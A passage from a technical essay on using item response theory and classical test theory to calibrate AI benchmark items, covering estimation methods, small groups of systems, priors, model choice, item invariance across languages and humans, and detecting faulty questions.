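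Zhou and colleagues fitted a 4PL to 41,871 items with only 12 systems, so each item's four parameters depended on at most 12 answers. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 2¹² = 4,096 different patterns, so at least 37,775 items must repeat another item's pattern. The likelihood gives no basis for distinguishing items with identical answers.

### An item that splits the group perfectly

With small groups of systems, some items also have no finite estimate. For example, suppose four systems have abilities −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two weaker ones miss an item that the two stronger ones solve. If b = 0, the probability of these four answers is σ(0.5a)² × σ(1.5a)², which keeps rising as a increases, so no finite a maximizes it.

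| Discrimination (a) | Probability of the four answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

The probability of the observed responses rises towards 1 as the curve approaches a vertical step, so maximum likelihood pushes the discrimination a towards infinity until the software stops at some limit. The difficulty is uncertain too, because a step anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 fits equally well. Yet an ordinary item with a true discrimination of 1 would produce this pattern 26% of the time.

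The usual remedy is a prior that makes extreme values less plausible before the analyst sees the answers. If the logarithm of a has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, its most probable value given the four answers is about 0.23, which corresponds to a = 1.26.

With few systems, controlling the discrimination parameter *a* alone may not be enough to make a 2PL converge. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* fitted a 2PL to data from 15 systems, with a penalty that pulled discriminations towards 1. The discriminations stayed below 1.7, but the fit had not converged after 333 iterations. Ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2. The 1PL did converge, and it reproduced the original ranking exactly.

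### Five ways to fit the curves

Joint maximum likelihood treats every ability as a fixed unknown. It alternates between estimating abilities and estimating item parameters, as in Birnbaum's procedure, and assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) rejects it because of the "incidental parameters problem". Each new system adds another ability to estimate, so the item estimates can stay biased no matter how many systems there are. In a Rasch model with two items, for example, the estimated gap between their difficulties is twice the true gap, even with a million examinees.

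That objection matters for short tests, but much less for MMLU. The bias in the Rasch case is roughly a factor of J/(J − 1), where J is the number of items, so with MMLU's 14,042 items the bias is under 0.01%. Perfectly split items are a more serious problem for joint estimation on a long benchmark with few systems.

Marginal maximum likelihood instead assumes a distribution of abilities, usually normal, and averages over it. The standard algorithm works like this:

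1. Choose a grid of possible abilities, such as −4 to 4 in steps of 0.2, and give each value a weight from the normal curve.
2. For each system, use the current item parameters to calculate how probable each grid value is, given the system's answers.
3. For each item, add up these probabilities to estimate how many systems are at each grid value and how many of those solved the item.
4. Fit the item's curve to these counts, then return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

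This method can also work poorly on long benchmarks. If 5,000 items have an average information of 0.2, the standard error of a system's ability is about 0.03, much smaller than the steps in the grid. The system's true ability may then fall between two grid values, neither of which fits its answers well. A finer grid would help but takes longer to compute, and modeling three abilities instead of one cubes the number of grid points.

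Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with a guess for every parameter and repeatedly changes the guesses at random. It favours changes that make the observed answers more probable and fit the priors better. After many steps, the values it has visited form a sample from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. The spread of the sample directly measures the uncertainty in each parameter. Analysts usually assume normally distributed abilities here too, but can choose another distribution. MCMC takes a lot of computing time because every step may require recalculating probabilities for the whole response matrix.

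MCMC also needs checks that it has run for long enough. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which calibrated items on 12 systems, reports three common checks. R-hat compares several independent runs and should be close to 1. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws the run is equivalent to. Divergent transitions are steps at which the sampler failed to follow the shape of the posterior.

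Variational inference replaces that random search with an optimization. It usually gives each parameter its own normal curve and adjusts the curves' means and widths until together they approximate the posterior. This is fast enough for very large matrices. Analysts can also estimate the mean and spread of the abilities instead of fixing them, as *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does, but they still assume that the abilities are normally distributed.

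Using a separate curve for each parameter ignores correlations between parameters, which can make the results look too precise. For the hard item in the first table, the errors in a and b have a correlation of −0.86, because higher discrimination with lower difficulty fits the same answers nearly as well. With 100 systems, the standard error of b is 0.57, but an approximation that treats a and b as independent would give about 0.29. The estimates themselves can also be wrong. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared variational inference with finding the single most probable set of parameters. The two methods agreed closely on difficulty in the 1PL, but discrimination collapsed under variational inference in the 2PL and 3PL.

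Zhou and colleagues' neural estimator, PSN-IRT, has two networks. One takes a code identifying the system and outputs θ, and the other takes a code identifying the item and outputs its discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling. The 4PL formula turns these outputs into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to make the observed answers more probable. The codes contain nothing about the text of a question, so a new item requires retraining. PSN-IRT does not explicitly assume a distribution of abilities, which Zhou and colleagues count as an advantage because real abilities may not be normally distributed.

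They chose eight strong systems and deliberately added four weak ones, so the abilities probably form two clusters. Dropping the assumption that abilities are normally distributed doesn't add any systems between those clusters. If the systems had only two ability levels, the data would give two success rates per item. A 2PL curve can pass through any two rising points between 0 and 1, so the data could not test the curve's shape, and there would be too little information to also estimate a floor or ceiling.

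### Eighteen thousand simulated conditions

Nobody knows the true item parameters of a real benchmark, so real benchmarks can't show which estimation method is most accurate. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) therefore uses simulated response matrices. It takes item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generates answers under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 conditions, it compares marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type. It checks whether each method could run, and how reliable its conclusions were about rankings, predicted performance and the items.

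The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could produce unreliable rankings and item-level results when there were few systems or abilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with 50 systems and 10,000 items may therefore have trouble with both. Dividing the benchmark into smaller sets, as Li and colleagues did for ATLAS, makes the classical methods easier to run, but each item still has only 50 answers.

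The rankings can also be unreliable, which is more surprising because accuracy and θ usually rank systems similarly when every system answers every item. But the ranking in a 2PL depends on weighting each item by its estimated discrimination. If a few of these estimates are far too large, those items can dominate the weighted score.

An evaluator can run a smaller simulation before collecting any data. Ward's software package irtsim generates answers from a chosen IRT model, refits the model to them, and reports the bias and error of the estimates and how often the confidence intervals contain the true values. The simulated abilities should resemble those of the systems the evaluator expects to test. If the systems on a leaderboard form two clusters, a simulation with normally distributed abilities would understate the estimation error.

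### What happens to the most discriminating items in a second group

Evaluators often choose the most discriminating items for a short test, which makes estimation error worse because it favors items whose discrimination was overestimated. Suppose all 5,000 items have a true discrimination of 1, and 100 systems give each estimate a standard error of 0.26. The 25 highest estimates would average about 1.76 by chance alone. Estimates for the same items from a second group of systems would average 1, or 57% of the first average.

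Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this kind of check on their safety benchmarks. They randomly split the systems into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second half. The table gives averages over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
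|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

They used a log-normal prior for discrimination and a normal prior for the item's intercept, which determines its difficulty. They report that the priors left most parameter estimates unchanged, and they recommend such regularization as standard practice for groups of this size.

A prior helps by pulling each estimate toward the typical value for other items. If true discriminations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and an item's estimate is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.26, the best combined estimate is about 1.57. The larger the standard error, the closer the result is to 1.

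The results without priors clearly show that the raw estimates were too high, but the percentages with priors don't show that the priors improve the choice of items. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would score 100% on this check while providing no information about which items are best. Evidence of better item choice would require testing whether both halves select many of the same items, or whether the chosen items predict other answers better.

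Leaving out one system at a time is also a weak test of whether difficulty estimates are stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* removed each of its 12 systems in turn, re-estimated the difficulties from the other 11, and compared them with the original estimates. It concludes that the difficulties are stable and that 12 systems are adequate. But the two sets of estimates share 11 systems, so they would agree even if the items did not differ in difficulty. If every answer were a coin toss, the share of the 12 systems that solved each item would still have an expected correlation of √(11/12) ≈ 0.96 with the share of the remaining 11. Comparing estimates from two separate groups of systems would be a stricter test.

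*Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which builds benchmarks for embodied AI, uses a bootstrap to see how much its estimates vary. It repeatedly draws systems from the original group at random with replacement and refits the IRT model each time. It also compares the results with a classical measure, the difference between the success rates of the top and bottom systems on an item, which is finite even when the item splits the group perfectly.

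### Choosing among the 1PL, 2PL, 3PL and 4PL

Since extra parameters improve the fit automatically, analysts need a rule for how much improvement justifies them. Suppose 192 systems answer 500 items. Letting each item have its own discrimination instead of a common one adds 499 parameters. Three common rules require different improvements in the log-likelihood:

| Rule | Required improvement |
|---|---|
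| Likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level | 276 |
| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | 499 |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | 1,312 |

The AIC subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, and the BIC subtracts half the logarithm of the number of examinees, which is 2.6 units here. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the observed improvement in log-likelihood would be surprising if all the discriminations were equal. Its usual threshold assumes many more examinees per parameter than benchmarks have.

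Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the test rejected equal discriminations on all eight safety benchmarks. Adding a guessing floor improved the AIC on only one benchmark, and adding a ceiling as well improved it on none. The BIC never favoured anything more complex than the 2PL. Fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, although some of that range must come from estimation error.

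The case for a floor is understandably weak on benchmarks where systems write free replies to harmful requests, because the systems have no options to guess from. Even on multiple-choice tests, the floor is hard to estimate, because only systems with ability far below an item's difficulty provide much information about the floor, and a group of strong systems may include no such systems.

A simpler IRT model can also give more accurate estimates even when its assumptions are slightly wrong. With 100 systems and a standard error of 0.26, estimating each item's discrimination separately is more accurate on average than using a common value only if the true discriminations have a standard deviation above 0.26. If they vary less than that, the 1PL's false assumption of equal discrimination adds less error than the noise in the 2PL's estimates. A 2PL with a good prior is a compromise between the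 two and is probably the best choice for a group of this size.

### A thousand systems from fifty families

Even a leaderboard with thousands of entries may not solve the problem of sample size, because many of the entries are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* calibrated items on 1,000 open-weight systems, but these included only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and came from 50 combinations of base family and size.

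Related systems give less information about the items than unrelated ones, and an exact copy gives none. Redundancy therefore makes item parameters less precise even when they are estimated from a thousand systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* calls it harmless in that case, though it repeats its system-level statistics without the duplicates. Suppose the 50 combinations have 20 systems each, and the answers of related systems have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability. By the formula used earlier for dependent items, each set of 20 gives as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3 unrelated systems. The thousand systems are then equivalent to about 150 unrelated ones, and the standard error of the medium item's difficulty is 0.18 instead of 0.07.

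Related systems answer alike in ways that a single ability doesn't capture. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability of a correct answer in one MMLU subject. The points formed several curved bands, and systems derived from Mistral made up most of the upper one.

An ordinary bootstrap or random split hides this problem, because closely related systems end up in both halves. It is safer to resample whole families, or to keep each family in one half of the split. Running one system many times doesn't add examinees either, as Takayama and Shimizu point out. It gives a more precise estimate of that system's chance of answering each item correctly, but the item's curve describes differences between systems.

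### Using answer probabilities as well as marks

An evaluator who can't find more systems may be able to learn more from each one. A right-or-wrong mark records only whether the system chose the correct option, while the probability q that it assigned to that option may be 0.51 or 0.99. Takayama and Shimizu replace the mark in the log-likelihood with this probability:

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

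Here P is the probability of a correct answer under the 2PL. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula for a right or wrong answer, so the same analysis can include systems with right-or-wrong marks and systems with probabilities. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating abilities and estimating item parameters, as in joint maximum likelihood.

In their simulations with 100 items, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of systems, for both marks and probabilities. Adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 systems with only marks reduced the estimated error slightly more than adding another 100 with marks. But adding systems with marks to 100 systems with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse.

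Extra data can make an estimate worse. For example, suppose we take a simple average of marks and probabilities that vary around the same true value, with a variance of 0.20 for marks and 0.02 for probabilities.

| Data averaged | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 marks | 0.045 |
| 200 marks | 0.032 |
| 100 marks and 50 probabilities | 0.031 |
| 100 probabilities | 0.014 |
| 100 probabilities and 50 marks | 0.023 |
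| 100 probabilities and 1,000 marks | 0.013 |

Each of the 50 noisy marks gets the same weight as a precise probability, so adding them increases the error. With enough marks, the noise would average out. Takayama and Shimizu's method also gives every answer equal weight. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its variance would avoid the increase in error in this example.

The size of the gain depends on how much less the probabilities vary than the marks. Takayama and Shimizu chose that variance for their simulation rather than estimating it from real systems. They then applied the method to MMLU, with probabilities for 6,465 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, marks for 57 from HELM, and both for another 22. For those 22, HELM's marks tended to give higher ability estimates than the leaderboard's probabilities. When they counted only whether the leaderboard's most probable option was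 correct, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the kind of data rather than the systems.

Some items could not be measured even with 6,500 entries. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. An item with zero discrimination has a flat curve, so it has no meaningful difficulty, however many systems answer it. The method also doesn't work for all current systems, because some providers don't release answer probabilities, and a system that reasons at length before answering has no direct probability for each option.

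### Testing an IRT model against a simple baseline

An evaluator can compare an IRT model with a simpler rule by hiding some answers and predicting them with both:

1. Divide the filled cells of the response matrix at random into five parts and hide one of them.
2. Fit the IRT model to the other four parts and predict each hidden answer.
3. Make the same predictions with a simple rule.
4. Score both sets of predictions, then repeat with each of the other parts hidden.

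A reasonable baseline for a system's chance of solving an item is the share of systems that solved it, plus the difference between this system's accuracy and the average accuracy. If 70% of systems solved an item, and a system's accuracy is 80% where the average is 60%, the predicted chance of success is 90%. The evaluator should keep predictions between, say, 1% and 99%. A Rasch model is another useful baseline for a 2PL, since comparing the two shows whether the discriminations improve the predictions.

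The score should depend on the predicted probabilities, not just on which outcome is predicted to be more likely. Suppose one method gives a 95% chance of success to each answer in a hidden group, another gives 90%, and 90% of the answers are correct. Both methods predict success every time, so both are right 90% of the time. But the geometric mean of the probabilities they give to the actual outcomes is 0.71 for the first method and 0.72 for the second, because the first is overconfident. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* used the negative logarithm of this measure, known as cross-entropy, to compare IRT models with between 2 and 15 abilities. It chose five, balancing predictive accuracy against simplicity.

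Zhou and colleagues also predicted hidden answers, but compared PSN-IRT only with other IRT methods. With a 4PL, variational inference predicted 72.0% of the answers correctly and MCMC 70.7%, similar to maximum likelihood and well below PSN-IRT's 80.0%. All four methods used the same formula for the curve, so the difference comes from how they fitted it to 12 systems. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the systems had answered between 58% and 78% of the hidden items correctly. A rule that always predicted success would therefore have scored in that range, and the three older methods may have done no better. PSN-IRT would have beaten this rule, but perhaps not one that used each item's success rate.

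Zhou and colleagues' other checks can't show how well 12 systems calibrate an item. They refitted PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items, and the new parameters correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 systems, so the correlations show little about what parameters a different 12 would give.

The evaluator should choose which data to hide based on the intended use. Hiding single cells tests whether the IRT model can fill gaps in an existing matrix. If the goal is a short test for new systems, the evaluator should hide entire systems during calibration, then reveal a few of their answers to estimate θ and predict the rest. Closely related systems should be kept on the same side of the split, because a near-copy in the calibration group would make the hidden system easier to predict than a new one.

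## Do item parameters hold for new systems, other languages and humans?

Even a large calibration group rarely includes the systems an evaluator most wants to measure. Short tests, adaptive tests and linked scales reuse old item parameters on new systems, and some researchers also apply them to translated questions or place people and machines on one scale. These uses all require invariance, meaning that an item has the same parameters in both groups. In their teaching guide *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, Hambleton and Jones (1993) write that IRT's item parameters do not depend on the examinees, while classical item statistics do, and they call this invariance perhaps the most important difference between the two theories.

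### One item in two groups

Classical analysis describes an item by the proportion of examinees who solve it and by the correlation between success on it and the total score. Both numbers change with the group of examinees. For example, an item with a = 1 and b = 0 could be given to a weak group, where half the systems have θ = −2 and half have θ = 0, and to a strong group, where half have θ = 0 and half have θ = 2.

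| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at θ = −2 | 12% | no such systems |
| Chance of success at θ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success at θ = 2 | no such systems | 88% |
| Proportion correct | 31% | 69% |
| b on a shared scale | 0 | 0 |
| b if each group's mean ability is set to 0 | 1 | −1 |

An item can look hard in one group and easy in another, although a system with θ = 0 has the same chance of solving it in both. The classical measure of discrimination also depends on the group, because it changes with how widely abilities vary. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, the correlation between success and ability is 0.76 in a group split evenly between θ = −2 and θ = 2, but 0.24 in a group split evenly between θ = −0.5 and θ = 0.5.

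Item parameters are invariant across two groups only if the IRT model holds in both, with the same curve for each item. Hambleton and Jones state that parameters are invariant only when the model fits the data, so fitting an IRT model isn't enough to make them invariant. The analyst must also link the two groups' scales. If the strong group's mean ability is two units higher, setting each group's mean to 0 makes every item look two units easier in the strong group. A few shared systems, or a few items trusted to be invariant, are enough to estimate that shift and remove it.

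The proportion correct doesn't shift by the same amount for every item. From the weak group to the strong group, it rises by 38 percentage points for the item with b = 0 but by only 6 for an item with b = 4. Converting the proportions to log-odds makes the shifts more similar (1.6 and 2.0) but not equal.

### Classical and IRT statistics in school tests

In 1998, Fan complained that the field had taken IRT's superiority for granted. Fan compared the two theories on human test results and found no evidence that IRT item parameters were more stable between groups than classical item statistics.

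*An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (Progar and Sočan, 2008) repeated the comparison with data from an international study of primary schools. About 3,900 pupils from six European countries had answered 39 mathematics items, and a similar number had answered 37 science items. Progar and Sočan calculated each item's statistics separately by grade, gender and country, then correlated them across groups.

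| Correlation between groups | Mathematics: classical | Mathematics: 2PL | Science: classical | Science: 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, two grades | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Difficulty, six countries | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.859 | 0.835 |
| Discrimination, two grades | 0.894 | 0.930 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Discrimination, six countries | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.601 | 0.514 |

IRT did slightly better in most of the mathematics comparisons and worse in all of the science ones. The 2PL fitted the mathematics items better. A fit test rejected 30% of them and 51% of the science items, and the science test clearly measured more than one ability. Progar and Sočan conclude that IRT parameters are more stable only when the model fits.

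Part of IRT's advantage also doesn't show up in correlations, because a shift that affects all items alike leaves them unchanged. In a Rasch model, a harder item has a lower proportion correct in every group, so classical difficulties rank the items in the same order everywhere. The proportion correct may therefore be enough to sort items from easy to hard, but comparing systems that answered different items requires the actual values of b. In the mathematics data, those values were nearly the same in both grades once the scales were aligned, whereas the proportions correct differed because older pupils knew more.

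### Testing for differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if examinees of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving it. A gap between the groups' overall scores is not DIF, because one group may be more able.

The Mantel–Haenszel test looks for DIF by comparing only examinees of similar ability. Suppose developers A and B have 15 systems each, and an analyst sorts all 30 into a weaker and a stronger band. On one item, the results are:

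| | A: solved | A: missed | B: solved | B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker band | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Stronger band | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Overall, 10 of B's 15 systems and 5 of A's 15 solve the item, so B's odds of success are four times A's. Part of this gap arises because B has more strong systems. In the weaker band, the odds are 2 to 3 for B and 2 to 8 for A, a ratio of 2.7. In the stronger band, they are 8 to 2 and 3 to 2, again a ratio of 2.7. The test combines the bands into a single ratio, which would be about 1 without DIF. Here it is 2.7, so the item is about one logit harder for A's systems than for equally able systems from B. But with only 30 systems, chance alone would often produce a ratio this large. The test can also miss an item that favours A among weak systems and B among strong ones, because the two effects cancel.

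In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the test to compare 21 OpenAI systems with 11 Anthropic systems on 398 items from HarmBench, which measures whether systems refuse harmful requests. Testing so many items makes false positives likely, so they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and set a threshold such that only 5% of these matrices had any item above it. In the real data, 13 items were above the threshold.

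HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers estimated a separate ability for each type and matched systems on those abilities, only one item was still flagged. Two systems with the same overall ability may differ in how readily they reproduce copyrighted text, so matching on overall ability can compare unlike systems. But matching by type could also hide a real difference. If one developer's systems did worse on every copyright item, the researchers would estimate a lower copyright ability for those systems and find no DIF.

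Poor estimation may have added to the 13 flags. The 2PL with one ability gave hidden answers a typical probability of 0.63, while the simpler Rasch model gave them 0.72, which suggests that the 2PL was poorly fitted. Stewart and colleagues add that systems from one developer are not independent examinees, which may inflate the apparent DIF. Their comparison of closed and open-weight systems illustrates how DIF differs from an overall gap, since the DIF test flagged no items even though the closed systems averaged 0.78 and the open ones 0.51.

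### The same questions in other languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested whether items keep their parameters when translated. About 100 open-weight systems answered 250 MGSM mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and a similar group answered 400 MMLU questions in each of seven. The researchers fitted the IRT models separately for each language, then compared the items' rankings on the parameters across languages.

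| Parameter | Mean rank correlation between languages, MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (2PL) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

On MGSM, the correlation between items' discrimination in English and in Japanese was −0.07, and the highest correlation for any pair of languages, German and Russian, was only 0.28. How well a problem separates strong systems from weak ones in English is therefore a poor predictor of how well its translation will.

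Noise in the estimates explains only a little of the low correlation between languages. When the researchers fitted the 2PL to two halves of the systems in the same language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at 0.61 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates from the full group would have a reliability of about 0.76, and correcting for that would raise the correlation between languages from 0.10 to roughly 0.14. Related systems in both halves may have inflated the 0.61, but it is far above the correlation between languages.

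The study interprets the guessing-floor result as a sign that success by chance carries over to translated items. That is plausible for MMLU, which is multiple-choice. But MGSM requires a numerical answer that a system is unlikely to guess, so the floor there may reflect something else, such as how many of the weakest systems already solve the problem.

Difficulty was the most stable parameter, but many items still changed in difficulty between languages. The researchers tested each language for DIF against English. Responses alone can't show whether every item is one logit harder in a language or every system is one logit weaker in it, so the researchers first aligned the scales. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages as anchors, then tested the rest. On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items differed significantly from English, with Swahili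 and Telugu highest at 63%. The average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 24% or 76%. On MMLU, 32% of the tested items differed.

These percentages exclude the anchors, the items that looked most stable. If none of MGSM's 63 anchors has DIF, then 36% of the items in the whole benchmark do, which is still a lot to carry over from English without checking.

The unstable discriminations matter when someone uses them to shorten a test. The researchers used results from 80% of the systems to choose the most informative half of the items in one language. They then ranked the remaining systems by accuracy on those items and compared that ranking with the full benchmark's ranking in another language. On MMLU, the median rank correlation was 0.88 when they chose items with the 1PL, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. On MGSM, all three reached 0.95 or 0.96. Choosing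 items by average accuracy, a classical statistic, worked as well as the 1PL on both benchmarks. All the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

### What a study of cultural knowledge assumes

Some researchers build invariance into their IRT model instead of testing it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a question has the same difficulty in every language, so they attribute any difference in success between languages to the system's ability. On culturally neutral questions, their systems always did better in English, by 0.79 logits on average. They subtracted this gap from the gap on questions about local culture. The remaining difference favoured the local language in 98% of cases, which they interpret as better access to local knowledge.

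However, the neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural ones were translated from the local language into English. If translation in either direction makes a question 0.35 logits harder, the subtraction yields an apparent local advantage of 0.7 logits even if no system has better access to knowledge in either language. The study reports average advantages of 0.68 to 0.95 logits for groups of languages. Native speakers checked the translations into English, and the researchers kept only the good ones, which should reduce the problem. But many items shifted in the DIF test, so the assumption needs checking before anyone relies on the size of the advantage.

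### Are questions that are hard for people hard for machines?

Item parameters may also differ between people and machines placed on the same scale. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 language models on 549 reading, history and economics questions from US national school tests and 504 questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For each question, they compared the share of students who answered correctly with the probability that a model assigned to the correct option.

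The systems matched the students most closely on the easiest Cambridge reading questions, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and larger systems did not clearly match the students better. In a second comparison, which used IRT curves fitted to the students' answers, some systems were significantly *more* confident on the fourth-grade history questions that students found harder. The researchers had adjusted each system's temperature to match the students on the same data, so they regard the results as a best case.

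These correlations compare one system at a time with a large group of students. One system's probabilities are a noisy guide to which items are hard for machines in general, and an average over many systems might match people better. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2021) used answers from human workers and from 240 language models that varied in architecture and training. The questions asked whether one sentence implies another. How well models match people seems to depend on the kind of question. Item statistics from the models matched the human ones consistently well for some kinds of reasoning and consistently poorly for others. The paper also cites the 2019 study by Lalor's group, which found a strong correlation with human item parameters on other language datasets.

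If item difficulties estimated from people don't hold for a system, its place on the human scale depends on which questions it gets. Suppose a Rasch model calibrated on people gives questions about obscure facts a difficulty of 2 and questions about counting letters a difficulty of −2. A system answers 88% of the fact questions correctly and 12% of the letter questions. Its estimated ability is 4 from the fact questions, which puts it above almost everyone, and −4 from the letter questions, which puts it below almost everyone. A test with both kinds would give an estimate in between that depends on the proportion of each. Before calling a score on such a scale "human-level", an evaluator should test the items for differential item functioning (DIF) between people and systems.

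### Calibrations that age

A new generation of systems is also a new group. If it differed from the old one only in having more of the same ability, the old item parameters would remain correct, though many items would become too easy to be useful. But two things can make the parameters wrong.

Item parameters can fail to hold for a new system if test items have leaked into its training data. Suppose a system with ability θ = 0 takes 100 items, each with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 1. Without leakage, it should solve about 27. If 20 of the items have leaked and it solves all of those, its expected total rises to 41.5, and the old item parameters give an ability estimate of 0.66. Leakage inflates its accuracy too, so neither classical test theory nor item response theory prevents the error here.

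Item parameters can also shift because systems improve more at some abilities than others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that larger language models mainly gained knowledge, while models that reason at length gained most in mathematics, logic and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Suppose a new generation is 3 logits better than the old one at mathematics and 1 logit better at recalling facts. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of item, its single θ rises by about 2 logits. The mathematics items then appear one logit easier than in the old calibration, and the factual items one logit harder. An adaptive test could rank two equally able new systems far apart if it happened to give one mostly mathematics items and the other mostly factual ones.

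When Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on later systems, the error in θ rose by half. Changes in the item parameters could explain this, but so could the difficulty of measuring unfamiliar systems. An evaluator can check for changed items more directly by treating the old and new generations of systems as two groups in a DIF test. Items that pass can serve as anchors, and the evaluator can recalibrate the others on the new systems. This works only if the parameters of most items haven't changed. If three quarters of a benchmark has leaked, the leaked items will look normal and the rest will look unusually hard.

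### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues rate the difficulty of each item by reading it, without needing results from a group of examinees. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above", with a description and three example questions for every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another covers how unusual an item is, since a familiar one may be in the training data, and the last covers its volume. A question that combines ten simple additions is harder to get fully right than one addition, but it has the same level on the arithmetic scale and a higher one for volume. They also measure separately how hard the answer is to guess.

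The method has four steps:

1. A language model applies the scales to every item. A story in which a character holds a false belief about where her marble is may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for arithmetic.
2. A new system answers a fixed collection of rated items.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot how the system's success falls as the demand rises, and read its ability from the curve.
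4. They train a statistical predictor, called an assessor, on the item ratings and the system's results, and use it to estimate the system's chance of success on new items.

In the simplest case, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. An IRT difficulty doesn't explain the failure in this way. Estimating it also requires answers from other systems, whereas an evaluator can rate the demands of a question that no system has seen. A system's ability profile also doesn't change when someone adds stronger systems to a leaderboard.

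Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 items from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. Their assessors predicted success on single items better than baselines that used numerical representations of the text or fine-tuned language models. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the assessors' training data. An ordinary IRT model can't predict success on new items, because it has no parameters for them. But the baselines also work from the text, so beating them doesn't show that rated demands are more accurate than estimated difficulties for items that many systems have already answered.

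The ratings don't depend on the systems under test, but they do depend on the language model that assigns them. The researchers checked that model's ratings against human ones, and an evaluator who uses a different model would have to repeat the check. Only the ratings carry over to a new system, which still has to take the test because its ability estimates and its assessor both come from its own answers.

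A low rating also doesn't guarantee that an item is easy for a machine. People wrote the scales around concepts meaningful to them, and a system may fail for reasons that none of the 18 scales describes. Two items with identical ratings could differ greatly in difficulty, or be equally hard for one family of systems but not for another. Evaluators can test for this as they would with any calibrated item, by matching systems on ability and comparing their success on the item.

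## Which theory is better at finding faulty questions and unusual systems?

Comparing systems of similar ability can reveal an item that is unusually hard for one group, but it helps less with an item that is faulty for everyone, such as one with a wrong answer key. A few such items can change a ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before other researchers revised the benchmark's faulty questions, and second afterwards. Checking thousands of items by hand is too expensive, so evaluators need statistics that pick out the suspicious ones. They can use similar statistics to find systems whose answers look odd given their scores.

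### Proportion correct and item–rest correlation

Besides the proportion correct, classical item analysis uses the item–rest correlation, which is the correlation between success on an item and the score on all the other items.

Leaving the item out of the score matters on a short test, because each item makes up a large part of the sum score and so inflates its own correlation with it. In the small response matrix of systems A to D, only C solved item 5. Success on that item correlates at 0 with the sum score, but at −0.52 with the score on the other four items, where C tied for last place. On a benchmark with a thousand items, the two correlations would be almost equal.

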